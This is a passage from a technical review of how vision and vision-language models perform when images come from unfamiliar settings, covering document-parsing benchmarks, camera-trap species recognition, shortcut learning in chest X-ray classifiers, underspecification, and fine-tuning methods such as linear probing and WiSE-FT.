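OmniDocBench consists mainly of clean digital pages. For *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), Cui, Zhou and colleagues took all 1,355 pages of the previous version and made five new images of each. One is a scan of a printed copy, which is the closest of the five to a clean page, and one is a photograph of the page on a screen. The other three are photographs of the printed page, one each with the page warped, badly lit and at an angle to the camera. The words on the page stay the same, so differences between a model's five scores come from how the page was captured. The table gives three of the five conditions.

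| System | Parameters | Scanned | Warped | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 0.9 billion | 92.1 | 86.0 | 77.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 0.9 billion | 93.4 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 0.9 billion | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| GLM-OCR | 0.9 billion | 92.7 | 90.7 | 85.4 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 1.2 billion | 92.1 | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 3 billion | 89.6 | 66.5 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 235 billion | 89.4 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
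| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 89.5 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 84.4 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro is as accurate on tilted pages as on scanned ones, while DeepSeek-OCR 2 scores 28 points lower on tilted pages. Both results fit the rule, but those for GPT-5.2 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 don't. GPT-5.2 loses more than 9 points, while PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 loses 2 and ranks first in all five conditions.

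The three versions of PaddleOCR-VL are the most informative comparison because they have the same number of parameters, so model size can't explain the differences in their results. The first version scores almost 15 points lower on tilted pages than on scanned ones, while the later two score about 2 points lower. According to Zhang and colleagues, version 1.5 included specific work on distorted pages. Versions 1.5 and 1.6 also use the same layout model, which can trace the outlines of tilted and curved regions. Better training and a better layout model probably both helped.

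For version 1.6, Zhang and colleagues looked for pages that the model still read inconsistently after training on more than ten kinds of altered image. They took eight copies of version 1.5 saved near the end of its training and had each read every training page under 16 mild distortions, such as blur, noise and small shifts. This gave 128 readings per page, and the team scored each page by the gap between its most dissimilar readings. They used the least consistent 1% to search a large pool of documents for similar pages, which they labelled mostly by comparing the output of several other parsers.

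Four of the seven people who wrote *Real5-OmniDocBench* also worked on PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, so the team that chose the five kinds of damage had been training its own parser to cope with distorted pages. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn to handle known kinds of damage, but weaker evidence about damage that its developers didn't anticipate.

### New pages are harder than damaged ones

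*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which uses new pages and also varies their condition. Language models wrote its 1,475 documents as web pages, and a browser turned them into images. The documents are of 66 kinds, including invoices, medical records and contracts. Because they are new, they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. Each page comes in a clean version, a version with simulated damage, and a recaptured version, such as a phone photograph of a printout or a compressed screenshot. The paper tests 58 models and presents none as its authors' own.

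The first five systems in the table have between 0.8 and 1.2 billion parameters. The other five are general VLMs that are missing from the OmniDocBench ranking.

| System | OmniDocBench v1.6 | PureDocBench, clean | PureDocBench, recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 96.9 | 87.2 | 69.1 |
| OvisOCR2 | 96.5 | 81.5 | 66.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.3 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 95.8 | 75.9 | 62.6 |
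| GLM-OCR | 95.2 | 68.7 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 83.0 | 75.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | – | 83.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | 80.0 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 74.2 | 61.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 72.3 | 68.0 |

GLM-OCR scores about 27 points lower on PureDocBench's clean pages than on OmniDocBench, and its score falls another 10 points on recaptured pages. Some of the 27 points must be due to harder pages, since even the best model scores only 87.2 on them. But difficulty can't explain why five parsers within 2 points of each other on OmniDocBench are up to 23 points apart on PureDocBench. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in breast-tissue models, which were equally accurate on familiar hospitals but differed widely on a new one.

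PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, the most robust parser on Real5-OmniDocBench, has the lowest scores of the five. It does worse even than version 1.5, which it beats on both of the other benchmarks. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* reproduces leaderboard scores for version 1.5 of 73.0 on clean pages and 60.5 on recaptured ones. The two versions may have run with different settings, so this one comparison does not prove a decline. The low scores still suggest that learning to read distorted pages does little to help a parser read unfamiliar kinds of page.

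Across all 58 models, the large general VLMs lost fewer points on average than the parsers when pages were recaptured or damaged. On recaptured pages, scores fell by 9.3 points for the general VLMs, 14.2 for multi-stage parsers, which find the regions of a page before reading them, and 13.0 for parsers that read the whole page at once. With simulated damage, scores fell by 1.8 points for the general VLMs, 5.2 for multi-stage parsers and 4.1 for whole-page parsers. The general VLMs averaged about 70 on clean pages and the multi-stage parsers about 67, so low starting scores don't explain the smaller drops. TeleOCR scored highest on clean pages, but Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash all scored about 6 points above it on recaptured ones.

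There are exceptions in both directions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.6 points lower on recaptured pages than on clean ones, a larger drop than the 8.7 points for Logics-Parsing-v2, a parser with 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.9 points higher on recaptured pages, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. Two annotators judged 83 of the recaptured pages illegible. Excluding those pages raised the recaptured scores by 2.3 points on average and barely changed the ranking.

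### Animals at a new camera

A camera trap is a camera left in the wild that takes a picture when an animal passes, so the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. In 2018, Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed in "Recognition in Terra Incognita" that classifiers trained at one set of camera locations did poorly at others. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) explain in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* that the models had learned to associate species with the vegetation and lighting at particular cameras, which did not help them identify animals elsewhere. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* later halved the error at new locations by removing the background.

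Later models of this kind did better, but by varying amounts. Fergus and colleagues cite a model trained on images from the United States that was 81.8% accurate on Canadian images of the same species, and another that was 90% accurate at 227 new camera stations in Gabon.

In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested four general VLMs, all small enough to run on hardware in the field, against BioCLIP, a specialist contrastive VLM with 300 million parameters trained on curated images of living things. The models had to choose among 96 species, first on clear photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings, and then on camera-trap images. The last column gives the camera-trap score as a share of the score on clear photographs.

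| Model | Clear photographs | Camera traps | Loss in points | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 89.0% | 71.0% | 18.0 | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5% | 34.2% | 22.3 | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7% | 25.2% | 11.5 | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2% | 22.8% | 16.3 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5% | 18.2% | 12.3 | 60% |

Every model lost accuracy, by 9.6 to 26.6 points across both test sets and prompts with and without a list of species. Accuracy also dropped when an answer only had to give the right genus or family, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that blur, darkness and half-visible animals caused most of the loss. If so, the camera-trap images are largely a harder version of the same task, and the drop overstates the effect of an unfamiliar setting.

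Zhou and colleagues also point out that BioCLIP's loss of accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of the best VLM, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. That is true in percentage points, but BioCLIP kept 80% of its accuracy and Qwen3-VL kept 61%. BioCLIP's accuracy on the clear photographs may also be inflated, because its training on public wildlife images could have included some of them, and this would exaggerate its loss. For someone running a camera trap, it is more useful to know that BioCLIP was correct about twice as often as a VLM some 27 times its size.

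The comparison with the smaller VLMs is less fair. Qwen3-VL 2B left almost half of the multiple-choice questions about camera-trap images unanswered, and these counted as wrong, whereas BioCLIP always picks a species. The 8-billion-parameter model almost always answered. All four VLMs ran in a compressed form that may have reduced their accuracy, but probably not by 37 points. The comparison included no frontier model, and there appear to be no published results for the frontier models of late 2026 on these images.

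Even a model with broad biological training can vary widely in accuracy from site to site. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a newer version of BioCLIP, at 546 camera traps without retraining it. Its balanced accuracy was above 90% at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% at 162. How to predict its accuracy at a new site is still an open question.

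Training a model on a site's own images can lower its accuracy. At 20 of the camera traps, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on everything a camera had recorded so far and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. The training images were few and mostly showed a handful of species, and both the animals and the background changed with the seasons. A more careful training method raised the average to 82.2%.

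### Breadth of training images and model size

In most of these comparisons, the range of relevant images in a model's training data is a better predictor of its performance in a new setting than the model's size. BioCLIP is the smallest model in its test and by far the most accurate on camera-trap photographs. The three versions of PaddleOCR-VL are the same size but perform very differently on tilted pages.

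Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested several animal-recognition systems on 31,131 camera-trap images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, all from sources independent of the regional training data. A YOLOv10 detector trained on regional images missed the animal in about a quarter of them. The best system used MegaDetector to find the animal and a regionally retrained classifier to name it. This version of MegaDetector is also a YOLOv10 network, but it was trained on millions of images from many projects. The system named the right species in 90.1% of images, so MegaDetector must have found the animal in at least about that many. However, MegaDetector has an easier task, because it only has to find the animal, not name it.

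SpeciesNet is an apparent counterexample in the same test. It was trained on tens of millions of images from around the world, yet it named the right species in only 53.0% of the test images, mainly because it gave a species name for only 57% of them and usually gave a broader group for the rest. When it did name a species, it was right about 93% of the time. Fergus comes from the group that released the regional YOLO detectors, which did little better than SpeciesNet, at 55.6% and 54.7%.

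Model size still matters. Eight Qwen3.5 models were tested on PureDocBench, and their training data is probably similar because they come from one family. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 12.8 points lower on recaptured pages than on clean ones. The gap shrank with each larger model up to the 27-billion-parameter one, where it was 6.2 points. It was 7.8, 6.3 and 6.4 points for the three largest models, which have 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. But these models use only 3, 10 and 17 billion parameters at a time, so their larger gaps don't show that size stops helping. Frontier models are both very large and very broadly trained, so their good results on recaptured pages don't show how much size and training each contribute.

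The evidence for the role of broad training data is also less direct than it looks. Only Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the range of images while keeping the model and the number of images the same, by removing drawings and paintings from CLIP's training data. The document and wildlife studies compare systems from different teams with different designs, and none measures how broad the training data was.

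The relevance of a model's training images can also be used to explain any result after the fact. One could say that PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 did well on tilted pages because its training included relevant images, and badly on PureDocBench because it did not. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure how far the new images are from a model's training images and predict its accuracy before running it. *ConnectomeBench2* found that such a distance predicted where accuracy would fall on brain tissue, but people outside a frontier laboratory cannot calculate it when the laboratory keeps its training images secret.

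## Why training in one setting fails in another, and what limits the damage

A model that does well in one setting may fail in another because it learned a cue that works only in the first. Its training images may also not have determined how it behaves in other settings, or fine-tuning may have damaged features that would have worked in both. General-purpose models also sometimes fail to connect what is in an image with the right word.

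### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training setting but not elsewhere, such as the vegetation in front of a particular camera trap. Chest X-rays contain many shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but in only about 1% of the others.

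The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The scores are AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both together | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

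The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined images, but on each hospital's images alone, it did about as well as the network trained only there. Most of the large apparent improvement on the combined images came from telling the hospitals apart.

AUROC is calculated from pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. About 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would order 0.915 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. The total is about 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured for a rule that ignored the images.

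A network trained only to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Technicians place a metal marker next to the patient to show left and right, and these markers differed between hospitals. Even without the marker, most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether the pneumonia network used this cue, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients each. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

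| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Test: both together | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at those two hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each of its scores could be off by about 0.09. Still, the drop in score from those two hospitals to Indiana was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets, and there was almost no drop for the balanced one.

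The problem is worst when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that several published COVID-19 detectors were trained on such data. They rebuilt a typical training collection from 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on it did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

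Networks trained on the Valencia images also did badly on the first collection, even though the Valencia positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling probably didn't cause it.

The team then swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive patient's X-ray and a COVID-negative patient's. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

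Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network can use it and still pass the test.

### Does a shortcut matter if the setting never changes?

In some workplaces, a shortcut can keep working because the model is used only where it was trained. A factory with one fixed camera can rely on an odd cue for years, as long as the cue is present when the model has to decide and nobody replaces the camera. A hospital might make the same argument for training a network on its own X-rays and using it nowhere else.

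But a single hospital usually contains more than one setting. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward patients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients. If the emergency department switched to the make of scanner used on the wards, a network that relied on signs of the scanner type to predict pneumonia could start overestimating it there.

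Some cues exist only because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that relies on the tube would do well on the hospital's records but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer network that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If the network is used before a doctor examines the patient, those marks are missing, so deployment changes the setting even within the same hospital.

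Even an accurate shortcut can mislead. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave gives the example of a network that classifies a patient as elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age may take the network's output as new evidence and count age twice.

So the objection holds only where the cue is stable, is present before diagnosis, and adds information the user doesn't already have. A hospital can't establish any of these conditions from a test on its own past records.

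### Underspecification

A model learns a shortcut when relying on the wrong cue improves its performance on the training data. Underspecification differs in that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and training does not favour the ones that also work in other settings.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. At first, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate

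β − 1/D

β is the rate at which one infected person infects others, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, the early case counts fit β = 0.2 and D = 10 (0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1) just as well as β = 0.6 and D = 2 (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1), so we can't tell from them which is right. About 15% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second.

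Because a neural network has millions of weights, many different combinations of their values can fit the same training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance details of training. Accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

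The effect on natural photographs was smaller. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Despite similar averages, two copies disagreed on about 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

The team found the same problem in medical images. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting point for fine-tuning. The networks' scores varied significantly more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Only 287 images came from the new camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

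Ordinary training choices can matter more than the seed. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet at two learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. The two versions differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on unfamiliar collections. Underspecification may also explain part of the wide spread that Miller and colleagues found on tissue images from a new hospital, although their models also differed in design.

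A laboratory can't use an in-distribution test to choose between models that all pass it. It would do better to train several copies, compare them on images from a second site, and then use a third site to estimate how well the chosen copy will transfer. These checks are still needed when starting from a larger pretrained network, because D'Amour and colleagues saw similar variation in one that Google had first trained on about 300 million images.

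### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can also make a good pretrained network worse in unfamiliar settings. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how with a two-dimensional example. The numbers here are chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 15x₁ + 15x₂. The network calculates one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight v. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 4, which is ideal because x₁ and x₂ matter equally. But x₂ = 0 in every training image.

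A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and adjusts only v. Fitting the training images requires 4v = 15, so v = 3.75. The network then computes 3.75 × (4x₁ + 4x₂) = 15x₁ + 15x₂, which is correct for every image, including those with a non-zero x₂.

Full fine-tuning adjusts b₁, b₂ and v together, with v starting at 0. If e is the error on an image, each small training step makes changes in proportion to

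- e · v · x₁ for b₁
- e · v · x₂ for b₂
- e · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) for v

Since x₂ is always 0 in training, b₂ stays at 4. b₁ and v grow together, keeping b₁² − v² at its starting value of 16. Training stops when v × b₁ = 15, which happens at b₁ = 5 and v = 3. The network then calculates 3 × (5x₁ + 4x₂) = 15x₁ + 12x₂. It fits the training images exactly, but for an image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 12 instead of 15.

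The error arises because v adapted to a feature that had changed only in the direction of the training images. In real networks, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images is less clear-cut. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more, as predicted, but the average changes were similar (0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones).

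### Two changes to fine-tuning

The example suggests that training the output layer first, and only then fine-tuning the whole network, would limit the damage. With v already at 3.75, the error on the training images is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Real pretrained features are never perfect, so the second stage still changes them, but much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. In the test above, they moved about a twentieth as far.

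Wortsman and colleagues' method, WiSE-FT, instead averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

θ₀ stands for all the original weights and θ₁ for all the fine-tuned ones. At λ = 0 the result is the original model, and at λ = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 when there is no other information to go on. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than the original.

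The table gives average accuracy from both papers. Kumar and colleagues tested models on ten shifts, including new continents in satellite images and drawings in place of photographs. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five unfamiliar collections. The two studies used different test sets and networks, so scores can be compared only within each study.

| Study | Method | In distribution | Out of distribution |
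|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |
| Wortsman and colleagues | Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Wortsman and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Wortsman and colleagues | WiSE-FT, λ = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

In both studies, the remedy raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 8 to 10 points over full fine-tuning without lowering in-distribution accuracy. Stopping training early was not a substitute. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test images to choose when to stop, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for a linear probe chosen the same way.

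Some datasets did not follow these averages. Full fine-tuning beat the linear probe by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10.1, a close re-creation of the training set, so distortion matters less when the new setting is similar to the old one. On the satellite images, training the output layer before fine-tuning the whole model raised accuracy on the new continents from 32.0% to 36.8%, but lowered it on the continent used for training from 56.5% to 51.8%.

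Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network. Averaging a fine-tuned model with the original seems to work because fine-tuning starts from the original and doesn't move far from it. In the simplest case, only the output layer has changed, and averaging the weights also averages the two models' class scores. If the original model scores "lemon" 4 points above "tennis ball" and the fine-tuned model scores "tennis ball" 1 point above "lemon", the averaged model scores "lemon" 1.5 points higher. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tended to have the larger leads on unfamiliar images and the fine-tuned model on familiar ones, so the averaged model usually agreed with whichever was better suited to the image.

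WiSE-FT needs an original model that can already do the task to some extent. An ImageNet network with a new output layer can't, so *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses a linear-probed version as the starting point. Averaging can help even when the original model is weak. Zero-shot CLIP scored under 30% on camera-trap and satellite images, yet averaging still improved on full fine-tuning in new places by 6.2 and 3.5 points, respectively.

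With LoRA, the averaging is especially easy. The fine-tuned weights are the original weights plus a correction, so averaging just multiplies the correction by λ:

W + λ(α/r)BA

A laboratory could therefore try several values of λ on images from a second site without retraining. It is uncertain whether the method helps today's generative VLMs as much as it helped CLIP, because Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports good results with the method on language models solving mathematics problems, but did not test it on images.

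### Adding training sites

Images from more sites can help with all three problems. They can weaken a shortcut, rule out some of the solutions that fit only one site, and cover directions that the original images left out. In the two-number example, including a few training images with a non-zero x₂ would have made fine-tuning correct the mistake.

Training a model on images from the setting where it will be used can help much more than a better fine-tuning method. In Mooraj and colleagues' crop study, training on field photographs raised ConvNeXt's score by 68 points, though part of the gain came from adding classes that the original training data lacked.

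How an organisation combines data from different sites also matters. In the pneumonia study, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-hospital networks. This is encouraging, although the intervals overlap. But the same network's score of 0.931 on its home hospitals was badly inflated. If the share of positive images is the same at each site, recognising the site no longer raises the score, so the home score is less inflated.

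When all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, balancing is impossible, and the only solution is to collect both from the same places. Some shortcuts can be detected before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether the label can be predicted from sharpness or contrast alone. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result rules out only the shortcuts that the networks test for.

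### Why general-purpose models also fail

Prompting a general-purpose model, instead of fine-tuning it on one hospital's images, avoids teaching it that hospital's shortcuts, but the model can still fail on unfamiliar kinds of image. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 datasets in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of their 2025 study of few-shot prompts. GPT-4V and Gemini identified more than 96% of everyday objects in one collection of photographs, paintings and drawings. On a yes-or-no question about lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, they scored 46% and 50%, no better than guessing.

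Zhang and colleagues considered whether the models might not understand the medical terms, extract the right visual features, or connect the features to the terms. Explaining the terms in the prompt raised Gemini's average across nine medical and molecular datasets by only 3.7 points and lowered GPT-4V's by 18.5. A linear probe on CLIP's features did far better than either model. They reasoned that newer models extract better features than CLIP does, so the models probably had adequate features but failed to connect them to the terms.

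That argument is incomplete because nobody outside the companies knows what features GPT-4V and Gemini extract. Ghosh and colleagues' finding that open VLMs scored below their own encoders is stronger evidence. The near-random scores are out of date, since Claude Opus 5.5 came fairly close to a trained specialist on single cells in Ge and Qiu's tests. But current models may still have trouble connecting features to terms, which could be why GPT-6 Astra mixed up types of cell nuclei.

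Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (October 2026). They trained LLaVA, the simple VLM in which a connector joins a vision encoder to a language model, after removing a few everyday concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from the training image-text pairs. The vision encoder had already learned to recognise these objects and the language model had already learned the words, so only the training that linked the two was missing.

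The resulting 7-billion-parameter model named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% for a version trained on all the pairs. It described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as a colourful kite. The test counted an answer as right only if it contained the exact word, so the pizza description counted as wrong even though much of it was correct. In a model with 210 million parameters, the score fell from 84.0% to 1.2%.

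The connector doesn't fill such gaps by itself. Suppose the encoder's features for a zebra equal its features for a horse plus its features for stripes. If the connector is a matrix that has learned to translate "horse" and "stripes", it will translate a zebra into the sum of those two words' representations. This gives "zebra" only if the language model's representations of the three words add up in the same way, and often they don't. Gideoni and colleagues tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models had the right answer among their ten closest matches more than 75% of the time, compared with less than 45% for vision models working from pictures of the same things.

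The team argues that larger models won't solve this, because images and text contain different information. They also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders, and those whose visual features were organised more like the language model's made fewer mistakes on four benchmarks known for VLM failures. This is a correlation and doesn't show that better alignment would cure the failures. For any particular concept, though, training on all the pairs is a remedy, since the version trained that way did well. A frontier model has probably trained on plenty of labelled pictures of pizza, but perhaps very few of a rare cell type or a local crop variety.

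Fine-tuning on an organisation's own labelled images can supply the missing pairs. Qwen3.5-9B did well on Li and colleagues' brain-tissue questions after LoRA fine-tuning, even though its vision encoder stayed frozen, so its visual features must already have contained the information it needed.

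## How the starting model and the training method change transfer

A team that fine-tunes a VLM has to choose a starting model and a training method. The starting model can be a general VLM or one already trained further on the team's field, such as medicine or satellite images. The usual training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce labelled answers. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Both choices affect how well the model performs in a new setting and which of its original abilities it keeps.

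### General and medical starting models

*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a VLM trained on millions of medical images is a better starting point than one trained on pictures from the web. The study compared general and medical VLMs from the same families, such as Google's Gemma 3 and MedGemma, on 12 medical datasets. For diagnosis, the team tuned contrastive VLMs with a linear probe. For questions about images, they tuned generative VLMs by training the connector and a LoRA correction. The brackets give 95% intervals.

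| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Questions about images (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model tuned | Medical ahead by 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | Medical ahead by 7 points (1 to 12) |
| Only the general model tuned | General ahead by 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) | General ahead by 9 points (3 to 14) |
| Both tuned, on kinds of image rare in medical training | General ahead by 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | General ahead by 6 points (0 to 11) |

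In the middle row, only the general models were tuned on labelled images, so the comparison mostly shows how much labels help. On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, tuning raised their average AUROC from 0.50, which is guessing, to 0.85. The tuning was "lightweight" in that it changed few weights, but CheXpert's training set has 223,414 X-rays. Even after tuning, the general models only came close to the best untuned medical model.

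The bottom row is the fairer comparison, because both models learned from the same labels. The tests that Zhong and colleagues call cross-domain don't measure transfer as defined here. One of the datasets consists of laser scans of the back of the eye, which were rare in the training data of medical VLMs. The team tuned every model on 8,254 of these scans and tested it on 1,746 others from the same dataset. This measures how easily a model learns a new kind of image, not how well a model tuned on one hospital's scans works at a second hospital, with another scanner and other patients. Zhong and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't capture changes of scanner, institution or population.

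The models also differ in size, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. On a set of retina photographs, the best tuned general model, BLIP-2, had an AUROC of 0.87, while the best tuned medical model had 0.81. But BLIP-2 has 1.2 billion weights, and four of the five contrastive medical models have fewer than 200 million. The three general models averaged 0.78, below the best medical model, and the test set had only 56 images. Medical pretraining seems to give no reliable advantage once a team has labels to tune with, but the evidence that it makes a model less adaptable is much weaker.

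A team that doesn't plan to tune anything has more reason to choose a medical model. *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* (2025) compared open-weight models without tuning them, and the medical ones often matched or beat larger general ones. The general models had up to 72 billion parameters, but the benefit of size levelled off towards the top of that range. The team could also use a frontier model. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scored higher than all the tuned general VLMs on the hardest set of questions in Zhong and colleagues' study.

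### Satellite and aerial images

Remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft, has dozens of specialised VLMs. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* and compared them with general VLMs, using both their own tests and published results. The table gives the best score for each kind of model on five benchmarks.

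| Benchmark and year of release | Best general VLM | Best remote-sensing VLM |
|---|---|---|
| RSVQA-HR, questions about which objects are present (2020) | 73.3 (InternVL3.5) | 81.2 (Falcon) |
| DIOR-RSVG, locating a described object (2022) | 59.6 (GLM-4.1V-Thinking) | 93.1 (RSThinker) |
| LHRS-Bench, mixed questions (2024) | 67.8 (GPT-4o) | 64.1 (ZoomEarth) |
| FIT-RSRC, relations between objects (2024) | 64.3 (Qwen3-VL) | 55.5 (SkySenseGPT) |
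| XLRS-Bench, very large images (2025) | 51.1 (Qwen3-VL, 235 billion) | 57.4 (ScaleEarth) |

General models lead on the two benchmarks from 2024 but trail on the newest one, so a benchmark's age does not fully explain which models do better. Overlap with training data explains more. Ma and colleagues checked each benchmark for this overlap and found that several remote-sensing VLMs had trained on RSVQA-HR or on the training images of the object-locating benchmarks. They found no such overlap for LHRS-Bench, which uses 108 newly collected images from Google Earth.

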